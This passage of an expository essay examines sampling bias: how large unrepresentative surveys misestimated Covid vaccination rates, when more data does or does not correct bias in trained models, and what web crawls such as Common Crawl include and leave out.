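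The Census Bureau did weight its survey by education and race. Only 14% of the people who answered its late-March wave had at most a high-school education, and weighting raised their share to the correct 39%. In that wave, 39% of this group reported having had a vaccine dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. Based on the rates for each education group, weighting by education lowers the overall estimate from about 52% to about 47%. The survey still overestimated uptake in the states by an average of 9 points that month, and the gap grew to 14 points nationally by May.

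Weighting like this corrects each group's share of the sample, but not for differences within a group between people who answered and people who didn't. Each respondent without a college education stood in for nearly three people. That works only if people who answer a text message from the Census Bureau are as likely to be vaccinated as similar people who ignore it. If trust in government affects both whether people answer and whether they get vaccinated, the respondents given extra weight don't represent the rest of their group.

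Bradley and colleagues suggest that political allegiance and rural residence may also have mattered. Political allegiance is correlated with both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys, but the Census Bureau isn't allowed to ask about it. Rural adults were less likely to be vaccinated and less likely to have home internet access, and neither large survey adjusted for where people lived within a state.

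Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The poll's error rose by only 1 point, so that it overestimated vaccination by 2 points when the Facebook survey was overestimating it by 11. Most of the difference between the two must therefore come from something other than the choice of weights, and they conclude that careful recruitment is at least as important as weighting.

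Some of the 17-point error may come from the wording of the question. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had received a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that an unvaccinated person might find the Axios–Ipsos version easier to answer honestly, because they could say yes on behalf of a friend. If so, part of the error came from false answers rather than selection. They offer this only as a possibility, since nobody had put both versions to the same population. Bradley and colleagues agree that the wording may have contributed, but think it could also have led people to misreport in the Axios–Ipsos poll.

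### The reply from the Facebook survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani belong to the group at Carnegie Mellon University that designed and ran the Facebook survey. Their September 2021 reply is to the second version of the preprint, not the *Nature* article, so some of the numbers differ. In that version, for example, the survey's effective sample size is 20. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that its purpose was never to estimate a national average.

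The survey was designed to detect sudden rises in symptoms within days, in particular cities or counties. This takes many responses, because each county needs enough of its own. The estimates can be too high or too low and still show a rise, as long as the bias changes slowly. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew somebody ill tracked official case counts closely across the states. This is a reasonable defence of the survey's design, although Bradley and colleagues note that the group also used it to publish national estimates of vaccination.

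The two sides disagree most sharply about ranking the states. A health department with limited money might want to know which states have the lowest uptake, and it only needs a ranking for that. Both teams compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of states in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. In late March, the correlation between the Facebook survey's ranking and the CDC's was 0.31 in the *Nature* version, which means they agreed on about 66% of pairs. Bradley and colleagues treated this as a sign that the survey's relative estimates were no better than its absolute ones. By May, the correlation had risen to 0.78, which means agreement on about 89% of pairs.

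Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that ranking the states in March would have been hard for anyone. Most adults were not yet eligible for a vaccine, and state rates lay between about 20% and 40%, so small errors could swap two states. To measure the difficulty, they simulated perfectly random surveys of different sizes. For each survey, they drew people from every state in proportion to its population, estimated each state's rate and ranked the states. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size and looked for the size at which the rankings were, on average, as accurate as the Facebook survey's.

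A sample of 20 people could not rank 50 states. Matching the survey's ranking required a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, close to the survey's worst date. It required more than 70,000 earlier in the year, and between 15,000 and 20,000 by summer.

So the survey was worth hundreds or thousands of times more for ranking states than for estimating the national average. It was still worth much less than a random sample of the same size, since 4,000 is under 2% of 250,000 and even 70,000 is only 28%. But the small, accurate Axios–Ipsos poll could not have replaced it for ranking states. That poll averaged about 20 people per state, and by the same simulation even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 would have ranked the states less well.

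As the ranking improved during the spring, the data defect correlation rose, which would normally indicate worse data.

### Levels and changes

Both sides of the disagreement about trends are partly right. Bradley and colleagues found that the two large surveys exaggerated how quickly vaccination was rising, while Reinhart and Tibshirani say that one of those surveys followed changes well. Their model, in which two groups have different but unchanging response rates, produces both results.

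In that model, the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the truth. Suppose true uptake rises from 50% to 53% in a week. The survey shows a rise from 60% to 63.6%, so it overstates the level by at least 10 points but the change by only 0.6. Over several months, these small errors add up. If uptake rises from 10% to 50%, the survey shows a rise from 12% to 60%, which overstates the change by 8 points. A biased survey can therefore measure weekly changes well even if it is inaccurate about changes over several months.

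Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) tested this on real data in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands*. They used the American survey and its international version, which also recruited people through Facebook, and calculated a separate effective sample size for each estimand (a quantity one is trying to learn).

| Quantity estimated from the Facebook survey | Median effective sample size |
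|---|---|
| Share vaccinated, US | 15 |
| Change in that share from one week to the next, US | 10,113 |
| Share vaccinated, India | 2 |
| Change in that share from one week to the next, India | 1,922 |

The Indian estimates of the average were even worse than the American ones. The survey collected about 25,000 responses a week and typically overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points. After weighting, 74% of its respondents had at least a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults. A telephone survey designed as a probability sample of about 2,700 people did better, but it was still wrong by 16 points and had an effective sample size of 9. Yang and colleagues found similar discrepancies across 85 other countries. Errors tended to be smaller in the developed countries of Europe and larger in low- and middle-income countries, especially in Africa.

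They also found that the data defect correlation was smaller in India than in the US (0.0040 against 0.0079), and inferred that selection was more biased in the US. But selection seems to have been more biased in India, where respondents were much less typical of the population. The Indian survey also reached a far smaller share of its population, which by itself makes the correlation smaller.

Comparisons between groups were also fairly accurate. The American survey correctly showed that women were more likely than men to be vaccinated, and its effective sample size was about 2,000 for the gap, compared with 7 for the overall rate over the same period. As with weekly changes, subtraction cancels the error that both figures share. If a survey overestimates uptake by 18 points among men and 15 among women, it understates the gap by only 3. The American survey typically understated the gap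 by that amount. A three-point error is minor in a national vaccination rate, but it could be a large part of a difference between men and women.

Yang and colleagues also used vaccination status to improve the survey's estimates of vaccine hesitancy, and the effective sample size rose from 13 to 7,896. This evidence is weaker because no official count of hesitant people exists, so they had to treat estimates from the Axios–Ipsos poll as the truth.

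Across very different populations and recruitment methods, these cases show that a sample of thousands or millions can estimate an average no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than 20 people. They do not show that such samples are equally poor for rankings, changes or associations between variables. Almost all the evidence on those uses comes from one survey programme and one subject. There, the survey was equivalent to a much larger random sample than it was for averages, though still one well below its actual size. Bradley and colleagues are right that nobody should assume this in advance. A survey that is unrepresentative on one question may also be unrepresentative on others, so researchers need a separate reason to trust each use of it.

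The cases also don't show how often large samples go wrong. People still study the *Literary Digest* poll because it failed so badly, but the same method had picked the winner in the previous five elections.

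## When more data removes sampling bias from a trained model, and when it does not

In the pandemic surveys, answers that were nearly worthless for estimating a national vaccination rate were still useful for ranking states and following weekly changes. A trained model differs even more from a population average, because it learns a rule that gives a separate answer for each input, such as a diagnosis for each patient or a next word for each passage. Biased sampling can distort the average without distorting the rule, or it can distort both, depending on how examples get into the data. A few changes to the council's tram survey illustrate the possibilities.

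### Selection that depends only on the inputs

Half of the town's million adults own a car. Among owners, 30% want a tram, and among everyone else 70% do, so 50% of all adults want one. This time, wanting a tram does not in itself make anyone more likely to answer, but 3% of the people without cars answer and only 1% of the owners do. The council gets 15,000 answers from people without cars and 5,000 from owners, and 60% of the 20,000 favour the tram. This is 10 points above the town's average, so the 20,000 answers give an estimate only as accurate as 25 random ones would.

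Now the council trains a model to predict a person's view from whether they own a car. Among those who answered, about 30% of owners and about 70% of non-owners want a tram, so the model learns the right rate for each group. Because the sample is lopsided, the same 20,000 answers give the same average squared error across the town as 15,000 random ones would. More answers still make the predictions more accurate.

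In what statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between the training data and the target population, but the relation between input and outcome is the same in both. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice in this case once there is enough data, provided that the model can represent the true relation. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable, which is also how developers train language models. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to limited data, proving that, for a broad class of models, no method using only the biased data can outperform maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

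Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* that a model gets the best expected score on any single input when its probabilities match the true ones for that input. If one parameter setting matches them for every input, it is the best setting for any mix of inputs. The mix then affects only how quickly the model learns each part of the rule.

The model does have to be flexible enough to match every input at once. If the council's model had no information about cars, it would have to give everyone the same answer, 60%, and more data would not correct it. A survey average is in this sense a model with no inputs, which is why biased sampling damages it so badly. A less extreme case is a straight line fitted to a curved relation, which fits best where most of the data is. Shimodaira found, as did Ge and colleagues, that ordinary training is no longer the best choice for such a model and that reweighting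 the examples can do better.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they come close to meeting the condition. This is plausible, but they do not measure it, and very large datasets can strain the capacity of even large models. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, describe the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model of limited size makes it worse at all of them because they must share its parameters. The decline tends to be greater for languages with little data. A developer with this problem may need a larger model as well as more data.

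### Inputs that never occur

One district of the town, across the river, has no internet access. Car owners there queue for the bridge every morning, and 80% of them want a tram, but none of them can fill in an online questionnaire. The model predicts 30% for them, as it does for all car owners, and another 100,000 answers from the other districts would only make that estimate more precise. Adding each person's district to the inputs would not help, because the model would have no examples from this one. Its prediction would be right if the district resembled the others, but the council couldn't tell from its data whether it did.

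The standard theory of selection bias, as presented in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008), assumes that every possible example has some chance of selection, because the correction divides by that chance and is undefined when it is zero. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) makes the same assumption. One of its examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems, and critics later found that it worked poorly in other American hospitals. If some kinds of patient never came to those three systems, millions more records from the same systems would not have added those patients to the data.

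Human decisions can create such gaps too. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. If judges always detain people with a certain record, the data contains no outcomes for those people. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections for selection bias often fail in such cases, even when the model has all the information the judges had.

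A larger crawl can collect more examples of things that are rare online. If one photograph in a million shows a particular kind of kitchen, a crawl of a billion photographs would contain about a thousand examples of it. If nobody has put photographs of that kind of kitchen online, developers need a source other than scraping.

### Selection that depends on the outcome

Suppose instead that car owners are as likely to answer as other people with the same opinion. Supporters of the tram, however, are 1.2 times as likely to answer as opponents, as in the survey that gave 54.5%. Then 34% of the car owners who answer want a tram, compared with 30% of all car owners. Among people without cars, 74% of those who answer want one, compared with 70% of the whole group. The rule is now wrong for both groups, and more data brings the model closer to 34% and 74%.

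Selection has multiplied the odds of support by 1.2 in both groups, so the model still ranks the groups correctly and gets the ratio between their odds right. This would no longer hold if the multiplier differed between groups, for example if drivers who wanted a tram were especially keen to say so.

This kind of selection is also harder to correct. As Cortes and colleagues explain, when selection depends only on inputs, developers can estimate it from examples without outcomes. The council, for example, could compare its respondents with a register of car owners. To correct for selection that depends on opinions, it would need the opinions of the people who did not answer.

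Often the outcome affects selection indirectly, through information that the model does not receive. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies this in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Only patients whom doctors test have a confirmed diagnosis, and doctors decide whom to test partly on clinical information that is not in the ECG. For example, among 1,000 patients with identical ECGs, 100 might have the condition. If doctors test 80 of those 100 and 120 of the other 900, then 40% of the tested patients have it. The model would learn a risk of 40% instead of the true 10%, and adding records from more hospitals with the same testing habits would not change that. Giving the model the information that prompted doctors to order a test would correct the bias, because selection would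 then depend only on the model's inputs.

The error can even favor the group that faced discrimination. If police search drivers from a minority on weaker suspicion than other drivers, a smaller share of the minority drivers they search will be carrying contraband. A model trained on those searches may then rate the minority as less risky than it really is. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that biased selection can have this effect, but only if the recorded outcome is accurate.

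In a real dataset it may be unclear which mechanism applies. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) describes models that detect electricity theft using the results of past inspections. Most of these inspections took place in one small city, for reasons hidden from the researchers. If the power company chose customers by location, a model given each customer's location could still learn from more inspections elsewhere. But if inspectors were following tip-offs, the customers they visited would be more likely to be stealing than others with the same records. A researcher who had only the inspection results couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

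### Labels and captions that are themselves slanted

A dataset can include everyone and still be labeled incorrectly. For example, a complete collection of photographs of doctors at work might have captions that call 20% of the women and 2% of the men "nurse". A flexible model trained on them would learn those percentages, and more exactly as the collection grew. If the captions were wrong at random, women and men would be called nurses at the same rate, which is why the noise that ALIGN overcame is an easier problem.

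*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, says that adding examples from excluded groups is an appropriate solution if selection bias is the only bias present. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) tested what happens when other biases are present too. In one experiment, an algorithm chose which new examples to collect to make an income-prediction model fairer to women. The model became fairer as the data grew when judged by the recorded labels. But when judged by the outcome those labels were supposed to record, it missed a larger share of high-income women than of high-income men from the start, and the extra data widened the difference. The paper found a similar pattern in detecting offensive language. It presents these as some of its starkest results, so they show that more data can make a model less fair, not that it usually does. They also show that a developer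 who checks a model only against the recorded labels may think the problem is going away when it is getting worse.

### Why generative models are a harder case

A generative model produces text or images rather than labels, and it is trained to match how often things occur in its training data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that maximum likelihood finds the model that fits the training distribution most closely, which can be far from the best model for another population.

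Suppose the council's 20,000 respondents, of whom 60% favour the tram, each write a comment, and a developer trains a language model on the comments. A user then asks for a comment from a townsperson, without describing the person. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to a favourable one. The training loss is

loss = −0.6 × ln *q* − 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. At that point the loss is 0.673. A model that used the town's true share, 0.5, would have a loss of 0.693, so training would move it away from the truth. More comments from the same sources would only bring *q* closer to 0.6. If the software always chose the likeliest kind of comment, every comment would be favourable. Post-training can change these defaults, but that is a different remedy from collecting more data.

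When a prompt doesn't describe the speaker, a language model has the same problem as the survey average. An image generator has it too when given the prompt "a doctor", which leaves the doctor's sex, age and country unspecified. Text has an additional problem. A language model predicts the rest of a page from its beginning, so if people are more likely to publish some opinions than others, selection into the training data depends on the outcome the model is predicting.

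A good reply is that users can give the model more context. If the prompt says that the speaker owns a car, the model can rely on what owners wrote. About 30% of owners favour the tram, and it no longer matters much that they wrote only a quarter of the comments. A researcher who wanted the town's average could ask about owners and non-owners separately, then weight the answers by each group's share of the population, which gives the correct 50%.

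The reply holds only if the prompt identifies the group, which many prompts don't, and if the members of the group who write online resemble those who do not. If the car owners who post comments are unusually angry about trams, the model will imitate angry car owners. Weighting by education failed to correct the bias in the Census Bureau's vaccine survey for much the same reason.

*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on using language models in social research, reports that models often predict people's votes well, but mainly because they are given each person's party or ideology, which is nearly enough to predict the vote by itself. The paper also notes that models are less accurate at simulating views that the training data underrepresents, such as those of rural people and minority language communities. Naming such a group in the prompt helps only if the model has learned enough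 about it.

### What happens to the gap between groups

To see how far more data can reduce performance disparity, it helps to split up each group's error, as Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) did in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*:

error for a group = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available inputs. Bias has a technical meaning here: it is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction, over many possible training sets, differs from the best one, often because the model is too rigid. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one particular training set instead of another. (For yes-or-no predictions, variance can reduce the error in places, because a model whose typical answer is wrong will sometimes be right by luck.)

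More data of the same kind mainly reduces variance. A better model can reduce bias, and more information about each person can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can be equally accurate for both unless developers supply more information about each person or accept less accurate predictions than the best possible.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more data on a model trained on census data to predict which Americans earned more than $50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners the model missed) by 40%. With the full dataset, the model still missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, and they estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The gap in false positives was already about 8 points, and they estimated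 that it would stay there.

A model's error is not always larger for a smaller group. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the records, even though white patients made up 71%.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law for groups, a formula for how each group's error falls as the data grows:

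error for a group ≈ *a* × (examples from the group)^(−*p*) + *b* × (all examples)^(−*q*) + floor.

The first term reflects what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, and the second reflects what it can learn from everyone's. The floor is the error that remains with unlimited data. Only a group's own examples made much difference in a task with pictures of animals and vehicles, while the total number of examples mattered more in predicting ratings from book reviews. The fitted values of *p* ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54 across five datasets, but Rolf and colleagues caution that quite different values could fit the same data.

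To illustrate, ignore the second term and let *p* be 0.25, which is within that range. Suppose the small group supplies one example for every hundred from the large group, and has a floor of 8% where the large group's is 5%. Setting *a* to 1 gives these errors:

| Examples, small group | Examples, large group | Error, small group | Error, large group | Gap (points) | Part of gap due to sample size |
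|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 18.0% | 8.2% | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 13.6% | 6.8% | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 million | 1 billion | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 | 0 |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the part of the gap due to sample size by 44%, since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. The three-point difference between the floors does not change, so a thousandfold increase closes somewhat more than half of the original gap. The small group's error above its floor remains about 3.2 times the large group's, however much data is added.

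A tenfold increase in data would cut the sampling part of the gap by 71% if the exponent is 0.54, but by less than 5% if it is 0.02. The reduction also depends on which group the added examples come from. Starting from the top row, adding 90,000 examples from the small group alone would reduce the sampling part to 2.5 points. Collecting ten times as much data from every group would take about 9 million more examples and reduce it only to 3.8 points.

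But adding a group's examples does not always help that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that a group's share of the training data is crucial in some tasks and makes no difference in others. It proposes that developers can predict whether the share will matter by checking how distinctly the model represents the groups internally.

### Whether the test is representative

Developers estimate these errors on test examples, which often come from the same sources as the training data. If some kitchens are missing from both, the test will not show how badly the model does on them. Slanted captions in the test can also make a model with the same slant look accurate.

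Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images*, apply Meng's identity to test sets, where *y* is 1 if the model gets an image right and *R* is 1 if the image is in the test set. Their argument concerns measuring accuracy, not training. They are right that a larger test set does not remove selection bias. Suppose a model is right on 90% of all the images it might be given, and the images it gets right are twice as likely to be in the test set as the ones it gets wrong. It will score about 94.7%, whether the test set has a million images or a billion.

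They also calculate that, to know a model's accuracy to within 5 points, testers would need at least half of all possible images, or 50 billion billion if there are 100 billion billion. This assumes that the data defect correlation stays at 0.1 however small the sample, but for a test set of a billion images out of 100 billion billion, the correlation could be at most a few millionths. If the images the model gets right were only 1.05 times as likely to be in the test set as the images it gets wrong, the model would score 90.4%, close to its true accuracy, even though the test covered almost none of the possible images.

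### Communities with different standards

Every example so far has had one correct answer, which Diaz and Madaio argue becomes less realistic as datasets grow. A model's score depends on whose examples and judgements are in the test. Larger datasets tend to include more communities, and these can disagree about what a good answer is, so a single score is more likely to misrepresent some of them.

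If 70% of the people labelling comments consider a joke harmless and 30%, mostly from one community, consider it offensive, a model that must give everyone the same answer will label it harmless. A larger sample with the same split won't change that. Diaz and Madaio cite research in which people from different demographic groups disagreed about which comments were toxic, and a study in India where fairness depended on caste and religion in ways that Western measures did not cover. Telling the model which community it is serving could help, but Diaz and Madaio point out that developers often don't know which communities are in their data or how to measure performance for each one.

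This argument is nearly the opposite of the worry that more crawling brings in more of the same people. A larger crawl that adds few new communities also adds few new conflicts, and Diaz and Madaio acknowledge that easily scraped data takes in new groups more slowly than a representative sample would. Their argument is therefore strongest where a developer has made the data more varied. It is also mostly conceptual. They ran no experiment of their own, and several of the results they cite, including those on toxic language and truthfulness, compare models of different sizes rather than datasets of different sizes.

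## What web crawls contain and leave out

Whether a bigger crawl brings in new communities depends on how writing gets into a crawl. A person has to be online and publish something on an open page. The crawler then has to find the page, the site has to allow crawling, and the page has to rank highly enough for the crawler to fetch it. Each step excludes some people, and a bigger crawl recovers only some of them. Most of the evidence comes from Common Crawl, which publishes its archive and statistics.

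### Who is online and who publishes

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, according to the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The other 2 billion are far from a random sample. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82% of people in cities are online, compared with 63% in the countryside. No crawl can collect pages that people offline never wrote. About 200 million people came online in the past year, though, and later crawls could include pages they write.

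Many people who are online publish nothing on the open web, and nobody seems to have a good current count of those who do. Country domains, such as .de for Germany and .ke for Kenya, give a rough idea of how uneven publishing is. Common Crawl reports that in early 2026, European domains supplied 29.7% of the pages in its archive and African domains supplied 0.61%. The Czech Republic's domain alone supplied 1.1%. Africa has about twice as many people as Europe, so European domains had roughly 100 times as many pages per person.

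This exaggerates the gap if African publishers mostly use .com, which can't be assigned to a continent. But even if they had ten .com pages for every page on an African domain, and Europeans had no .com pages, Europe would still have about nine times as many pages per person. Internet access differs only about threefold even between high-income and low-income countries, so it can't explain the whole gap. The rest must come from who publishes and which pages the crawler selects.

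### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's database of known web addresses held 25 billion entries in August 2023, according to Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). Common Crawl fetches a small part of them each month. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, described the procedure on a public mailing list in reply to Thrush's *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (2022).

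New addresses come from links on crawled pages, from a small exploratory crawl before each main one, and from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that websites publish for crawlers. The number of addresses that the database keeps for each site depends on the site's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from other sites:

centrality of a site = sum, over all other sites, of 1 / (number of links needed to reach it from there).

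A site that links directly to a choir's homepage adds 1 to the choir's score, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no route to it adds nothing. If 10 sites link to the choir and 60 others link to those 10, the 70 sites together add 10 + 30 = 40.

Before each crawl, a program scores every address in the database. It starts from the centrality score, adds a little for each day since the last fetch, and adds more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It subtracts points if the page was missing last time or if the crawler has not seen a link to it recently. It then drops addresses below a threshold and selects the highest-scoring ones from each site, up to a limit. Well-linked sites therefore contribute many pages to nearly every crawl, while a site with few links may contribute one page or none.

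Baack argues that this makes content from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to be included. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), which proposes using link centrality to choose training data, acknowledges a similar risk for regions and languages whose websites link to each other less. Baack's evidence is mainly interviews and documents, so it explains how the loss would happen but doesn't measure it.

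Common Crawl reaches well beyond famous sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability sample of 5.1 million text pages from 71 of its crawls. In August 2026, the least central 99% of domains held 70.5% of the text pages, and they included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. But the most central 1% had about 40 times as many pages per domain as the rest.

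A crawler's location also affects what it collects. Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, and Baack notes that multilingual sites tend to send them the English version by default. More crawling from the same place would collect more English versions. Crawling from other countries might correct this bias without collecting more pages.

### Crawling for longer and crawling deeper

The easiest way to get more data is to keep the crawler running. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, so the crawler had visited about two-thirds of them before.

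*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), by three Common Crawl engineers, models how domains recur across crawls from 2020 to 2025. The model fits best if about 40% of the domains in the crawler's pool form a permanent core that appears in every crawl, while the rest come and go. The core therefore makes up a larger share of each crawl than of the pool. Merging many crawls without removing repeated text gives these sites still more weight, while removing it leaves less new data than a developer would expect from the page counts.

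Common Crawl could instead crawl deeper by lowering the score threshold or raising the limit for each site. This would bring in sites that few others link to, so it could include people whom a longer crawl keeps missing. But Common Crawl's director told Baack that fetching ten times as many pages would reduce quality, because the extra pages would rank lower and include more junk.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) studies giving more of the crawl to sites whose pages score well with an automatic quality classifier. It acknowledges that this could reduce the representation of languages, regions and kinds of content that the classifier scores poorly. That loss would be harder to undo than one from filtering after the crawl because, as Paris and colleagues point out, no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

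Thompson (2022) argues in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* that the share of the web Common Crawl has covered cannot be determined. Servers create many pages on the fly, customised for the visitor and the time of day, so there is no complete web to measure against. Even the coverage of one website is hard to measure. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so the number of a site's pages in a single month's crawl can be much smaller than the number already collected.

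### Sites that refuse crawlers

A website can keep Common Crawl out by adding two lines to its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Baack reports that Facebook and other big social media platforms had long done this, and that a growing number of publishers, including the *New York Times*, were doing the same to stop AI companies using their work. The crawl misses people who write only on the blocked platforms, much as it misses people who are offline.

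*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited 14,000 web domains to measure the growth of restrictions on crawling. It examined the sources of C4, a cleaned collection of English text that Google made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, new restrictions in robots.txt files closed off to crawlers about 5% of C4's text and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers do not automatically read, restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text.

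The difference between 5% and 28% suggests that refusal is far from random, so these restrictions probably make a crawl less representative as well as smaller. If developers respect the restrictions, a bigger crawl can't correct for this, because all the additional pages come from sites that still allow crawling. Developers can get some of the missing text by paying for a licence or using archived crawls made before the sites refused.

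### Languages and regions

English was the main language of about 43% of crawled content in December 2024, according to Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues counted differently and found that 36% of text pages in August 2026 were only in English and another 25% combined English with other languages.

Much of this imbalance comes from the web itself. English is the language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Spanish and German each account for about 6%, although far more people speak Spanish. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, reports that languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. A crawler that copied every public page would reproduce this pattern.

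Repeated crawling has hardly changed the mix of languages. Between January 2019 and August 2026, Common Crawl captured 195 billion pages, counting repeats, but the share of text pages containing English fell only from 63% to 61%.

Common Crawl has used three main selection methods since 2008, and its figures for each continent's domains shifted sharply when it switched methods.

| Year | Main method of choosing pages | .com and .net | European domains | Asian domains | African domains |
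|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Common Crawl's own link ranking | 61.3% | 22.8% | 2.8% | 0.23% |
| 2015 | Lists donated by blekko, a search engine | 76.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.17% |
| 2018 | Harmonic centrality | 54.5% | 25.8% | 5.9% | 0.40% |
| 2022 | Harmonic centrality | 48.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% | 0.48% |
| 2026 | Harmonic centrality | 45.0% | 29.7% | 8.9% | 0.61% |

Europe's share fell by about four-fifths while Common Crawl used blekko's lists and recovered after it adopted harmonic centrality. The crawler's software also changed after 2012 and the web was growing, so these shifts can't be confidently attributed to the selection methods alone. Crawl size does not explain the improvement since 2018, because the African share rose by half even as the August crawl shrank from 2.65 billion pages in 2018 to 2.14 billion in 2026.

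Common Crawl is also trying to widen its sampling frame directly through its Web Languages project, which asks volunteers for links to non-English sites and uses them as starting points for the crawler. In the project's first year, 67 people contributed more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). That is a tiny number compared with 33 million domains, but each address can lead to many others. Each crawl may still include few pages from the new sites if their centrality is low.

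Older audits found similar imbalances. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues located the servers that hosted a sample of pages in C4. Just over half were in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had about 3% as many pages as the US. The real gap may be smaller, because a server isn't always in the same country as the author. An Indian business, for example, can rent space on an American server.

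The most direct test of whether coverage improved as datasets multiplied is another audit by Longpre and colleagues, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), which examined nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. The number of languages and countries rose, but their relative representation had not improved significantly since 2013. The audit recorded the countries of the organisations that built the datasets, so its geographic findings are only indirect evidence of whose words or voices the datasets contain.

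A model can become more accurate for a small group as the number of examples from that group grows, even if the group's share of the data stays the same. But if the model reproduces the proportions in its data, the added examples give little reason to expect it to represent the world more fairly.

### Machine-written pages

Some of the web's growth now comes from language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of Common Crawl's text pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice the earlier rate. (Machine-made text is older than chatbots. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's largest source was Google's patent site, which included machine translations.)

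These estimates depend on AI-writing detectors, which make mistakes. Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors, measured false alarms on pages crawled before 2022, when humans wrote almost every page, and used labelled test texts to estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed. Their main detector caught only 36% of the AI-written text in a test of languages other than English, so the results for those languages depend heavily on the correction for detector errors.

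Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same main detector as Visokay and colleagues on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. It found signs of AI in about 10% of pages from July 2026, and in 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for all English-only pages. Missed AI text explains little of the gap between 10% and 33%. If the detector caught about 72% of AI-written English, as it did in their tests, correcting for misses would raise Pew's 10% only to about 14%. The two studies probably also differed in how much AI editing they counted, or in how sure the detector had to be.

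AI text is most common on the sites that a deeper crawl would reach. It appeared on 27.5% of text pages from the least central domains, compared with 11.6% from the most central. A deeper crawl would still add a lot of human writing, but more than a quarter of the pages it added might reproduce patterns from earlier models' output. Developers can avoid most AI text by using crawls from before 2022, although those contain a smaller share of pages from African and Asian domains.

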